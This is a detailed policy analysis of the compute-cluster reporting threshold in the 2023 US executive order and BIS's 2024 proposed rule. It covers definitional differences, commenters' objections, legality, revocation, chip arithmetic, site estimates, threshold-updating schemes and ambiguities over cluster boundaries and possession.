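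BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Zero was plausible because BIS also wrote that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold.

### Two definitions of a large cluster

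The proposed rule used a different definition of a cluster from the order's, and only the order's ever had legal effect.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data centre | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Peak capacity | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
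| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| One multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Counts as two operations |
| Event that triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession |

The order and the proposed rule can treat the same hardware differently. A cluster that exceeds both capacity thresholds falls under only the order if its machines are all in one data centre on a 200-gigabit network. If the owner splits it between two data centres and connects them at 400 gigabits, it falls under only the proposed rule. The proposed rule also made it harder to decide where a cluster ends, because it dropped the single-data-centre condition.

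BIS specified how to treat sparsity, which could otherwise have doubled a cluster's score. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS, the advertised figure that includes sparsity. An owner of 60,000 H100s who used that figure would have had to report a cluster of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second, but the dense figure gives about 0.6 × 10^20, which was too low to require a report. The note on multiply-accumulate steps prevented owners from halving the score by counting each step as one operation.

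BIS's wording helps explain why people mix up the two versions. In its request for comments, BIS wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions, then asked for views on "updated" ones. The regulation itself contains only the updated conditions. In its comment, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) described the thresholds as based on those in the order. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) recommended a registry of large groups of chips and took its definition from the order, including the conditions of a single data centre and a network speed of 100 gigabits a second.

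### Objections to the reporting schedule

An agency normally answers comments when it issues the final rule. BIS never issued one, so replies to the comments have to come from its proposal and from other writers.

The trade groups objected most to the quarterly schedule. CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only annual reports. Both thought the estimate of 333 hours per company was far too low. The Chamber said a report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model testing and legal teams, as well as staff who forecast customer demand for computing. The forecasters matter for clusters because a cloud provider's plans for the next six months depend on their forecast.

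BIS had defended quarterly notices because they would provide timely information and fall on dates that companies could plan around. For clusters, however, reports twice a year would have lost little. With a six-month look-ahead, two notices would cover the whole year, and BIS would still learn of a planned cluster before the company acquired it. Annual reports would leave half the year uncovered, and BIS might learn of a cluster only after it was running. Frequent reports are easier to justify for models, whose abilities can change between filings. Chaudhry wanted companies to disclose unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovering it.

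CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The proposal was inconsistent on this. The regulation's phrase "coming into possession" suggests a single event, after which the owner would only need to affirm that it had no new activity. Under the preamble in the Federal Register, however, a company would have to keep filing for as long as it met the reporting requirements, with a simple notification if nothing had changed. CCIA suggested letting owners affirm that the cluster was still in operation, which is close to what the preamble describes and would have given BIS a current list of clusters with very little effort.

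### Secrecy and self-reporting

BIS called the information extremely sensitive but proposed to collect the notices by email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment does not help much if the password is emailed separately to the same inbox, because an intruder could read both messages. It suggested a secure portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software companies. The trade groups also wanted BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records.

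Section 705 partly addresses the second concern because it restricts disclosure. It doesn't prevent hacking, but BIS could have fixed the filing method without changing the rest of the rule.

The Future of Life Institute's comment raised the opposite concern, that BIS would know too little. Chaudhry proposed that data centres report the models and numbers of their chips, that chip makers report large sales, and that BIS compare these records with what cluster owners declared. Later, mechanisms built into the chips could confirm their location and use. BIS's proposal had no such independent check, so it would have been hard to detect from the notices alone that an owner had left out a cluster, by mistake or on purpose. However, cross-checking would require many more companies to report, and the government would hold far more commercial information than under BIS's proposal.

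### Is computing power the right trigger?

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, accepted that the government would benefit from knowing more about the AI industry but called computing thresholds a poor measure of risk. It wanted thresholds based on performance, because a model trained with little compute may be more dangerous than one trained with a lot. It also worried about open-source projects, in which many people contribute to a model and it may be unclear who owns or possesses it.

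Both points concern models more than clusters. An owner can report a cluster before anyone trains a model on it, when there is no performance to test yet. A cluster of this size also has an identifiable owner, even if the people who train a model on it are in several countries. The Center's argument is a good reason not to treat a large cluster as dangerous in itself, but the cluster clause did not require anyone to treat it that way.

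CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to use principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that all companies would calculate compute in the same way. The proposed rule partly standardized the calculation for clusters by specifying how to treat sparsity and multiply-accumulate steps, but it did not specify a numerical precision, so two owners of identical clusters could have reported different totals.

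### Was the reporting duty legal?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian-leaning group, called for BIS to withdraw its proposed reporting rule, arguing that AI was not an emergency that justified using the Defense Production Act. At a U.S. House hearing in early 2024, a member from South Carolina had called the reporting requirement executive overreach and "quite frankly, illegal", citing a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. She argued that the Act exists to secure critical goods in a war or emergency, and that an AI emergency would have no natural end.

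In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) accepted that section 705 was a plausible source for the reporting duty, but stressed that the president may use it only to carry out the Act's own purposes. Presidents had used the Act mainly for tangible shortages, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read a power of great economic or political significance into a statute unless Congress clearly granted it.

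Bullock and colleagues considered the public arguments against the order legally dubious, including the claim that the Act concerns production and not restriction. Section 705 mentions studies of industrial capability, and counting the clusters that can train large models is fairly plainly such a study. The cluster clause therefore looks easier to defend than the demand for red-team results. Mehra took much of her evidence that the order's aims were vague from its opening passages on matters such as fraud and bias, but section 4.2 cites national defence and critical infrastructure. BIS's estimate of at most 15 companies also makes the economic stakes look small for a major question, even if the companies were right that 5,000 hours was too low.

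The critics' case was probably stronger against the proposed rule than against the survey, because a survey can end when the study is complete, while the rule would have required quarterly reporting with no end date. Bullock and colleagues, writing before BIS published the rule, knew of no lawsuit against the order. Even Mehra thought courts would probably accept an order requiring companies to disclose security weaknesses if the president tied it to threats from foreign adversaries.

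### Revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which lists it among the orders it revokes. Some accounts credit the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which deals specifically with AI and was signed three days later. That order refers to Biden's order as already revoked and instructs officials to review the actions that agencies had taken under it.

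BIS had not finalised the reporting rule by then. In November 2024 AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version since, and the revocation removed the instruction the rule was meant to carry out.

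The Defense Production Act outlasted the order. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported that Congress had extended the act through September 2026. Trump invoked another part of it that October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so the act was evidently still in use. A president could try to ask about clusters again under section 705 without a new law, but would probably face the same objections as before.

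BIS does not appear to have published any results from the January 2024 survey. The confidentiality rules protect each company's answers, but Commerce has published general assessments of other industries, including one on information and communications technology in 2022. Without a similar summary, outsiders cannot tell whether any company reported a cluster that met the order's definition.

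## How many chips make a cluster of 10^20 operations a second?

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations a second at 16 bits, but only about 50,500 at 8 bits. It needs fewer chips if they are newer models.

According to SemiAnalysis, the GB200, from the generation after the H100, does 2.5 petaFLOPS at 16 bits. NVIDIA's specification for the 72-chip rack works out to the same speed per chip without sparsity. The GB200 is four times as fast at 4 bits. The later GB300 is no faster at 16 or 8 bits, but NVIDIA lists its 4-bit speed as 1,080 petaFLOPS per rack without sparsity, compared with 720 for the GB200.

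Ordinary eight-chip servers use a slightly slower version, the B200. Exxact, a hardware seller, lists 36 petaFLOPS at 16 bits with sparsity for a board of eight, which is 2.25 petaFLOPS per chip without sparsity.

| Chips needed for 10^20 operations a second | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | 50,500 |
| B200 (eight-chip board) | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 |
| GB200 | 40,000 (556 racks) | 20,000 (278 racks) | 10,000 (139 racks) |
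| GB300 | 40,000 (556 racks) | 20,000 (278 racks) | 6,700 (93 racks) |

The H100 gains nothing from 4-bit numbers, and the cloud company DataCrunch lists the same speed for it at 4 bits as at 8.

The highest count in the table is about 15 times the lowest. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 2.5, the difference between an H100 and a GB300 at 16 bits. The remaining factor of six comes from the choice of precision, which neither the order nor the proposed rule specified.

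### Which precision counts?

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits, one per cent below the threshold, and nearly twice the threshold at 8 bits. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the capacity of large AI sites, puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September 2024, nine days before BIS published its proposed rule. It was then the largest AI site in the institute's data. The choice of precision could have determined whether its owner would have had to report it under the rule.

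If the words "for AI training" describe the arithmetic and not the owner's plans, they exclude number formats that developers don't train with. When Biden signed the order, 16 bits was the usual format for training large models, so an owner could reasonably have used the 16-bit speed. DeepSeek later did much of the arithmetic for training its V3 model at 8 bits, and NVIDIA advertises the GB200's 8-bit mode for training and its 4-bit mode for running models. Because both texts use the theoretical maximum, 8 bits is probably the better reading for any cluster built since 2024.

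Under that reading, if developers start training large models at 4 bits, the threshold for GB300s drops from 20,000 chips to 6,700 without anyone amending the rule.

Both texts also count "integer or floating-point operations". The choice made little difference on the GB200, whose rack does 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second of either kind (with sparsity). The GB300 rack has the same floating-point speed, but NVIDIA lists only 24 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations a second for it. An owner who reported the integer figure would need 30 times as many GB300 racks to reach the threshold as one who reported the floating-point figure. The maximum presumably means the faster of the two, though BIS never said so.

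### From capacity to a training run

The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the speed the cluster actually achieves:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{total operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the cluster reaches in practice. At full utilisation, a cluster of 10^20 operations a second does 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% it takes 29 days. A cluster that just meets the order's reporting threshold could therefore take about a month to train a model that just meets the order's threshold for models.

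The calculation works only if both numbers refer to the same precision. If an owner calculates 10^20 operations a second at 8 bits but the developer trains at 16 bits, the cluster runs at half that speed and the training run takes 58 days.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10^20 operations a second would take about 145 days to complete that run at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI also estimates that the largest language-model runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year of growth at that rate, the largest run would take the same cluster about two years.

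### How many sites are above the threshold?

In June 2026 Epoch AI published capacity estimates for individual sites, in H100-equivalents at 8 bits. On the 16-bit reading the threshold is 101,000 of these, and on the 8-bit reading it is 50,500. Counting only capacity that the institute dated to 11 June or earlier gives these totals:

| | Above 101,000 (16-bit reading) | Above 50,500 (8-bit reading) |
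|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 3 sites | 8 sites |
| 11 June 2026 | 24 sites | 33 sites |

The 2026 figures leave out Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre in China, which the original table listed at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. According to Globaia (2026), a website that republishes the institute's data, the estimate was 31,885 by September, assuming the site holds about 213,000 H20s. An outsider who can measure a site's electricity supply but has to guess the type of chip can easily be wrong by a factor of four.

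For all but the record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate about 80% of the time. An error of that size could move six of the 24 sites below 101,000 and five other sites above it. Epoch AI also estimated that its data covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, although it had looked for the largest sites first. By September 2026 its coverage had grown to 44%, according to its *AI data centers*. The true number of sites above the threshold is therefore probably higher than 24, but some sites may hold several clusters that each fall below it.

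The number of companies grew much less than the number of sites. The table names eight owners for 23 of the 24 sites, with Google owning seven, and names no owner for the last site, in Malaysia. BIS had expected at most 15 companies to pass its thresholds, so on the 16-bit reading its estimate could still be right in 2026. For a reporting duty, the number of companies matters more than the number of sites, because each company would have added a few lines to a report it was already filing. A cap at the same level, however, would have blocked or delayed some twenty construction projects in a year.

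The largest sites far exceed the threshold. By late November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which is 15 times the threshold at 16 bits and 29 times at 8 bits. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site had grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. That trend rests on ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied the data within its likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

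*Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* projected that the leading system in 2030 would perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second at 16 bits, 200 times the threshold, with two million chips and a hardware cost of $200 billion. If growth continues at its pace since 2024, a site with that much computing power would arrive in early 2029, though money or electricity could run short first.

### Ways to keep a threshold current

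Suppose one company owns a large, old cluster of 100,000 H100s and another owns a compact, new cluster of 30,000 GB300s. The table shows how the fixed threshold and several replacements would apply to each cluster.

| Rule | 100,000 H100s | 30,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations a second at 16 bits | 0.99 × 10^20: below | 0.75 × 10^20: below |
| 10^20 operations a second at 8 bits | 1.98 × 10^20: above | 1.5 × 10^20: above |
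| Total TPP of 1.6 billion | 1.58 billion: below | 1.8 billion: above |
| 101,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits | 100,000: below | 75,800: below |
| Among the five largest sites, November 2026 | No | No |
| At least 10% of the largest site, November 2026 | 6.8%: below | 5.1%: below |

The order called for periodic revision, and BIS wrote in the Federal Register that updates might limit the number of companies its rule covered. But BIS's proposal, ten months after the order, kept the capacity figure at 10^20. If BIS had raised the figure 3.3-fold a year from September 2024, it would have reached about 1.4 × 10^21 by November 2026, and neither cluster would have met it at either precision.

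If an agency sets the threshold equal to the largest site and doesn't revise it, and the trend continues, the threshold will be only 30% of the largest site after one year and 9% after two. The EU has a similar problem with its training-run threshold. Ansari points out that the AI Act allows updates but contains no automatic formula, and cites a proposal by other researchers to raise the figure to 10^26 and review it periodically. Fixed review dates would help because officials would have to make a decision even when nobody is pressing them.

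With **total processing performance** (TPP), the threshold would not need to specify a precision for most chips. A threshold of 10^20 operations a second at 16 bits equals a total TPP of 1.6 billion, and an H100 contributes 15,832 at either 16 or 8 bits. The GB300 is an exception, because it scores 40,000 at 16 and 8 bits but 60,000 at 4. BIS's rule for single chips uses the highest score, so the 30,000 GB300s would total 1.8 billion and exceed the threshold because of their 4-bit mode, which their maker added mainly for running models. If the agency counted only precisions of 8 bits or more, they would total 1.2 billion and fall below it.

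H100-equivalents are easier to picture, but someone has to define them. A GB300 is worth 2.5 H100s at 8 bits, 3.8 by TPP, or 7.6 if each chip runs at its fastest. Epoch AI warns users of its cluster data that the unit is not well defined and gives a "sense" of size more than a precise measurement. That is precise enough for a chart, but not for a law with penalties. Either unit makes clusters of different chips comparable, but an agency would still have to revise the threshold to keep it from becoming outdated.

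A threshold based on **ranking** never needs a new number. A rule for the five largest sites would have covered Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta in November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates. The fourth and fifth sites had 770,000 and 769,000 H100-equivalents, a difference far smaller than the error in either figure. An owner cannot tell from its own records whether its site ranks fifth or sixth, so the agency would first have to collect data from many more than five owners. Rankings also change quickly. On 11 June Fairwater Atlanta ranked sixth, and an expansion that Epoch AI expected three days later would have moved it to second.

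**Indexing** ties the threshold to a fraction of the largest cluster. Epoch AI used such a rule for its older database of clusters, with the cut-off at about 1% of the largest. For machines built after 2024, it fixed the cut-off at 1,000 H100-equivalents. That cut-off doesn't rise as clusters grow, and it is now less than 0.1% of the largest cluster, Colossus 2.

If the threshold is indexed at 10% of the largest cluster, an owner can drop out of the rule without changing their own cluster. The 100,000 H100s would have been above the threshold in early June 2026, when the largest site had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and below it once Colossus 2 passed a million. Indexing also creates a legal problem. If BIS announced a threshold of 10% of the largest cluster reported to it, anyone could multiply by ten to get that cluster's size, which section 705 normally requires BIS to keep confidential.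 Using public estimates avoids this, but then a 30% error in a satellite-based estimate changes who must comply.

Ranking and indexing both make sense only if the leaders are all that matter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give reasons to move a training-run threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power, which is a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that falling prices bring smaller companies above it and that experience may show models of a given size to be harmless. The argument about algorithms applies to clusters too. The 100,000 H100s can train a better model in 2026 than they could in 2024, but an indexed threshold would by then have released their owner from reporting.

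Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful check on the index. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's. An American reporting rule would not apply to it, but most people in Washington would consider a Chinese site of that size important.

For a reporting duty, a total in TPP with a minimum precision and a yearly review looks like the best of these options. An owner can calculate its total without knowing anything about its competitors, and a threshold that is somewhat too low does little harm when so few companies have to report.

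### Does capacity still indicate risk?

The order was written mainly with training in mind, but much computing power goes to running models and to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, so scattered hardware can do it. The developer needs a tightly connected cluster mainly to adjust the weights.

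In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this later stage out of a model's training compute. They estimated that it usually used about 1% as much compute as the initial training run, and at most about 14% in the large models that they knew of. Leading developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, so their advice is out of date. BIS's draft in the Federal Register had defined training more broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

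A capacity threshold is less sensitive to this change than a training-run threshold, because a cluster's capacity is the same whatever it is used for. Heim and Koessler note that a capacity threshold covers possession of machines, which the owner can use for training or deployment. The network condition is its weak point, because a developer could generate attempts at ten sites of 10^19 operations a second each and adjust the weights at one of them, without any site being large enough to report.

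Running a model at scale carries its own risks, because a misused or badly behaved system can do more harm in a million copies than in one. Producing one token, a fragment of a word, takes about two operations for each weight the model uses, or 2 × 10^11 operations for a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations a second that ran at 10% of that peak would produce roughly 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies producing 50 tokens a second each. The 10% is an assumption, but at 1% the cluster could still run 100,000 copies.

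Capacity alone does not show which of these things an owner is doing. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so a large cluster may well belong to a company that trains no advanced models. Epoch AI's estimates for five of the developers also don't separate the computing power used for research, training and running models.

Peak speed also understates how well clusters of chips with fast memory, such as the H20, can run models. By the later estimate in Globaia's copy of the data, Zhangbei's H20s together have the peak speed of about 32,000 H100s, well below the threshold at either precision. Their combined memory speed, however, equals that of about 255,000 H100s.

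## Where does one cluster end and another begin?

An owner may know the peak speed of every chip it has and still not know whether to report them, because the total depends on which machines belong to the cluster. The executive order and the 2024 proposed rule each addressed this in a single phrase. BIS's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register, defines "company", "model weights" and "United States", but not "transitively connected" or "data center networking". Neither text is in force, but any later cluster threshold will also need wording that specifies which machines belong to a cluster.

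### The boundary words

Under the order, the machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". The words "in a single datacenter" already put them in one place, so "physically co-located" either repeats the point or excludes machines that are joined only by software. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager says that linked data centres can act as a "virtual supercomputer", and the word "physically" seems to exclude such arrangements.

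A "single datacenter" could be one building or a campus of ten. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, even if no network connects them. This works well for a public database, which can tolerate imprecise boundaries. Epoch AI measured the sites' land area from approximate outlines, ignoring exact property lines. But a company facing penalties would want to know whether a public road through its campus makes it two data centres.

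The word "transitively" sets no limit on how far a chain of connections can extend. The order stopped the chain at the edge of the data centre, but BIS dropped that condition, so the chain can continue over any fast link to another site. Read literally, the definition could treat one company's machines and a competitor's as a single cluster because the internet's trunk lines connect them, which BIS can hardly have intended.

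The phrase "data center networking" might limit how far a cluster can extend. If it covers only equipment inside a data centre, the proposed rule in effect kept the single-site condition it appeared to drop. If it also covers long-distance fibre, sites in different states can form one cluster. BIS's request for comments supports the wider meaning, because its version of the definition uses only the word "networking", but the regulation itself keeps the longer phrase.

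Network equipment mostly comes in standard speeds of 100, 200, 400 and 800 gigabits a second, so in practice "over 100" means 200 or more, and the proposed rule's "greater than 300" means 400 or more. Neither text specifies whether to measure one port, one cable or everything that runs between two buildings. Ten 100-gigabit connections could count as 1,000 gigabits a second in total, or as ten separate links that are each too slow to meet either threshold.

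The speed test also doesn't account for the number of chips that share the link. If 40,000 chips share one 400-gigabit link, each gets 10 megabits a second. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and it would take 27 seconds to send one 16-bit update for each of them over that link. Its training involved about 235,000 updates, so the transfers alone would take about 73 days. Two buildings with such a link would pass the speed test in both texts but would be poorly suited to training one large model by ordinary methods.

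### Three buildings on one campus

Suppose a company has three buildings, A, B and C. Each contains about 40,000 H100s, which together peak at 4 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits, and the machines inside each building connect at 400 gigabits a second. Fibre runs from A to B and from B to C. Each building is well below 10^20 operations a second, but the three together reach 1.2 × 10^20. The table assumes that the fibre counts as data-centre networking.

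| Fibre speed | Meaning of "single datacenter" | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits | The campus | 1.2 × 10^20: report | 1.2 × 10^20: report |
| 400 gigabits | Each building | 4 × 10^19 three times: no report | 1.2 × 10^20: report |
| 200 gigabits | The campus | 1.2 × 10^20: report | 4 × 10^19 three times: no report |
| 200 gigabits | Each building | 4 × 10^19 three times: no report | 4 × 10^19 three times: no report |
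| 400 from A to B, 200 from B to C | The campus | 1.2 × 10^20: report | 8 × 10^19 and 4 × 10^19: no report |

A and C have no direct link, but this makes no difference because both connect to B. In the last row, the company would come under the proposed rule as soon as it upgraded the link between B and C, without buying any more chips.

Google may have trained Gemini 2.5 on a campus much like this one. Epoch AI estimates that the model needed between two and 20 "pods" of Google's own chips, and suspects that they stood in two to four nearby buildings. Each pod has a peak of about 8.2 × 10^18 operations a second at 8 bits. Twenty pods in four buildings would come to 1.6 × 10^20 in total but only 4.1 × 10^19 per building. With only two pods, the whole system would be far below the threshold. Epoch AI worked backwards from the likely size of the training run, so these figures are rough.

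### Why companies link their sites

Companies link separate campuses mainly because of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the head of the largest American utility said that some places could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities may also prefer several smaller contracts in different regions, because they could more easily replace a customer that went bankrupt. A company that has used up the land or power at one campus can keep expanding by linking it to another.

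Linking data centres also helps to keep expensive chips busy. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance network that joins the company's Fairwater sites, so that Microsoft can move training, fine-tuning and other work to wherever there is room. The first two sites are in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. A Microsoft manager also spoke of "a network of sites supporting that one job", which is a stronger claim, because linked sites can share out separate jobs without training one model together.

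There is evidence of joint training from other companies. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes Google as saying it trained Gemini across several sites, and reports that OpenAI confirmed using more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI adds that in May 2025 NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft's two sites would have been separate clusters under the order, but under the proposed rule they could count as one. They might also be part of a much larger cluster, because the same network reaches Microsoft's earlier AI supercomputers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft would have had to report either way, because Epoch AI's figures from December 2025 imply a peak of about 10^21 operations a second for Atlanta alone, ten times the threshold.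 For companies of this size, the boundary affects only the number and size of the clusters they report.

### How far linking could go

Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical training run that used 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would contain about 3.7 million chips, with a peak of 2 × 10^22 8-bit operations a second. A ring of 4,800 km of dedicated fibre would connect the sites, which would exchange updates about every five seconds.

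Each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, of which only 24 are due to distance. Most of the rest is spent sending updates for a hypothetical model of 72 trillion weights at 6,000 terabits a second. If the sites did no computing during the exchanges, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centres.

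Lockwood reports that Microsoft put the capacity of its network in 2025 at up to 400 terabits a second. That is a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's design needs, but the same arithmetic suggests it could carry the updates for a model of 4.8 trillion weights just as quickly. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, has 2 trillion. This estimate of 4.8 trillion assumes that the full capacity is available between two sites, which may not be what Microsoft's figure means.

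The study shows that the network is affordable, but not that companies will choose to build this way. Epoch AI acknowledges that the power plants in its example probably could not spare so much electricity, and that getting permits for fibre across several states would be complicated. Long links also add places where a training run can fail. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses and to link sites only when they cannot get enough power in one place. By September 2026, the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

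Even the smallest of the 23 sites would have a peak of about 5.5 × 10^20 operations a second, so each would be reportable under either text. The boundary matters most for companies whose individual sites are below the threshold. Raising the threshold as clusters grow would make the boundary matter again for larger sites.

Epoch AI calls this arrangement decentralised training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for distant sites under one coordinator and "decentralised" for runs in which many parties contribute machines. The difference matters to a regulator because a decentralised run, unlike a distributed one, may have no company in charge that can file a report.

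Training runs that many parties carry out over the ordinary internet are still small. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest used about a thousandth of the computing power used for the leading models. The computing power of these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the organisers would have to gather an enormous number of machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, about a fortieth of the reporting threshold. A cluster threshold would miss these networks almost entirely, because their links are too slow and nobody possesses the whole network, but the omission is small for now.

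### Who possesses the cluster?

How both texts apply depends on who possesses the cluster, but neither mentions owning, operating or renting. This leaves unclear which company possesses a cluster when one owns the building, another owns the chips, a third runs the machines as a cloud service, and a fourth rents them to train models.

The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows how hard it can be to name one responsible company. Epoch AI calls it an OpenAI-Oracle site in one place and OpenAI's in another, and cites a third company, Crusoe, for the plan to supply its power. Epoch AI also warns that satellite images may not reveal who owns or uses a data centre.

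Suppose the three buildings count as one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. A landlord owns the buildings, and two finance companies each own half the chips. One cloud company runs everything. One AI developer rents three-quarters of the capacity, and another rents the remaining quarter.

| What "possess" means | Who holds how much | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the building | Landlord: 1.2 × 10^20 | One |
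| Owning the chips | Finance companies: 0.6 × 10^20 each | None |
| Running the machines | Cloud company: 1.2 × 10^20 | One |
| Using the machines | Developers: 0.9 × 10^20 and 0.3 × 10^20 | None |
| Any of these | Landlord and cloud company: 1.2 × 10^20 each | Two, for the same machines |

If the landlord and the cloud company both report, the government's total is 2.4 × 10^20, twice the true figure. An official could probably spot the duplicate, because the order required each report to give the cluster's location. A cluster that nobody reports is much harder to notice. Arguably, each finance company possesses part of a qualifying cluster and should report its half, but neither text says so.

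A duty that depended on use would also be unstable. The Fairwater network serves OpenAI, Microsoft's AI research team and Microsoft's Copilot products, according to TechInformed. If Microsoft can move capacity between them as demand changes, a customer could exceed the threshold one week and fall below it the next.

The cloud company is best placed to report because it knows how the machines connect and who rents them, whereas a landlord may know little beyond the power bill. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* for giving such duties to "compute providers", and note that these companies already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Their definition includes companies that run data centres for their own use, so that an AI developer could not escape the duties by calling itself its own supplier. Such a rule would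 still have to cover a tenant that rents an entire building and runs the machines itself, since the tenant is then the operator.

### Possible repairs

**Aggregating by owner**, or adding up all the AI chips that one company holds, would avoid most of the argument about buildings and cables. Heim and colleagues put the legal entity ahead of the physical location for their purposes, and a rule could do the same. It would affect a manageable number of companies. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI computing power at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so at most 155 owners could have held 101,000 each. The true number was surely much lower because a few companies hold so much of the stock.

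The drawback is that an owner's total is a poor measure of what its machines can do together. A company with 200 small sites that only answer users' requests would count the same as one with a single large training cluster. The rule would also need provisions for subsidiaries and joint ventures. If "owner" means whoever holds title to the chips, the two finance companies in the example still fall below the threshold, so it would be safer to add up what each company operates.

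**Aggregating by network** comes closer to measuring the ability to train a large model, but the required link capacity should depend on the size of the sites. In Epoch AI's hypothetical design, the link from the smallest site carries about 54 gigabits a second per chip. The 400-gigabit link between buildings of 40,000 chips carries 0.01 gigabits a second per chip. A minimum capacity per chip would distinguish these cases, unlike a fixed threshold of 300 gigabits a second. Officials would have to revise the minimum as researchers found ways to train with less communication, and inspectors would find capacity per chip harder to check than a count of chips.

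Lowering the threshold makes the boundary between clusters less important. At 3 × 10^19 operations a second, each of the three buildings would qualify by itself, whatever the speed of the fibre. But more companies would have to report, and it would still be unclear whether a campus of smaller buildings counts as one cluster. Separate reports also wouldn't show that the buildings work together unless companies had to report the links between them.

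It makes sense to combine these ideas for a reporting duty. An operator could add up all its AI computing power and, if the total exceeded the threshold, list the capacity of each site, the links between sites and the owners of the chips. Officials could then decide which sites belong together and match reports that describe the same machines. A cap would have to define the boundary in advance, because a builder needs to know beforehand whether a new hall or a new cable would be illegal.

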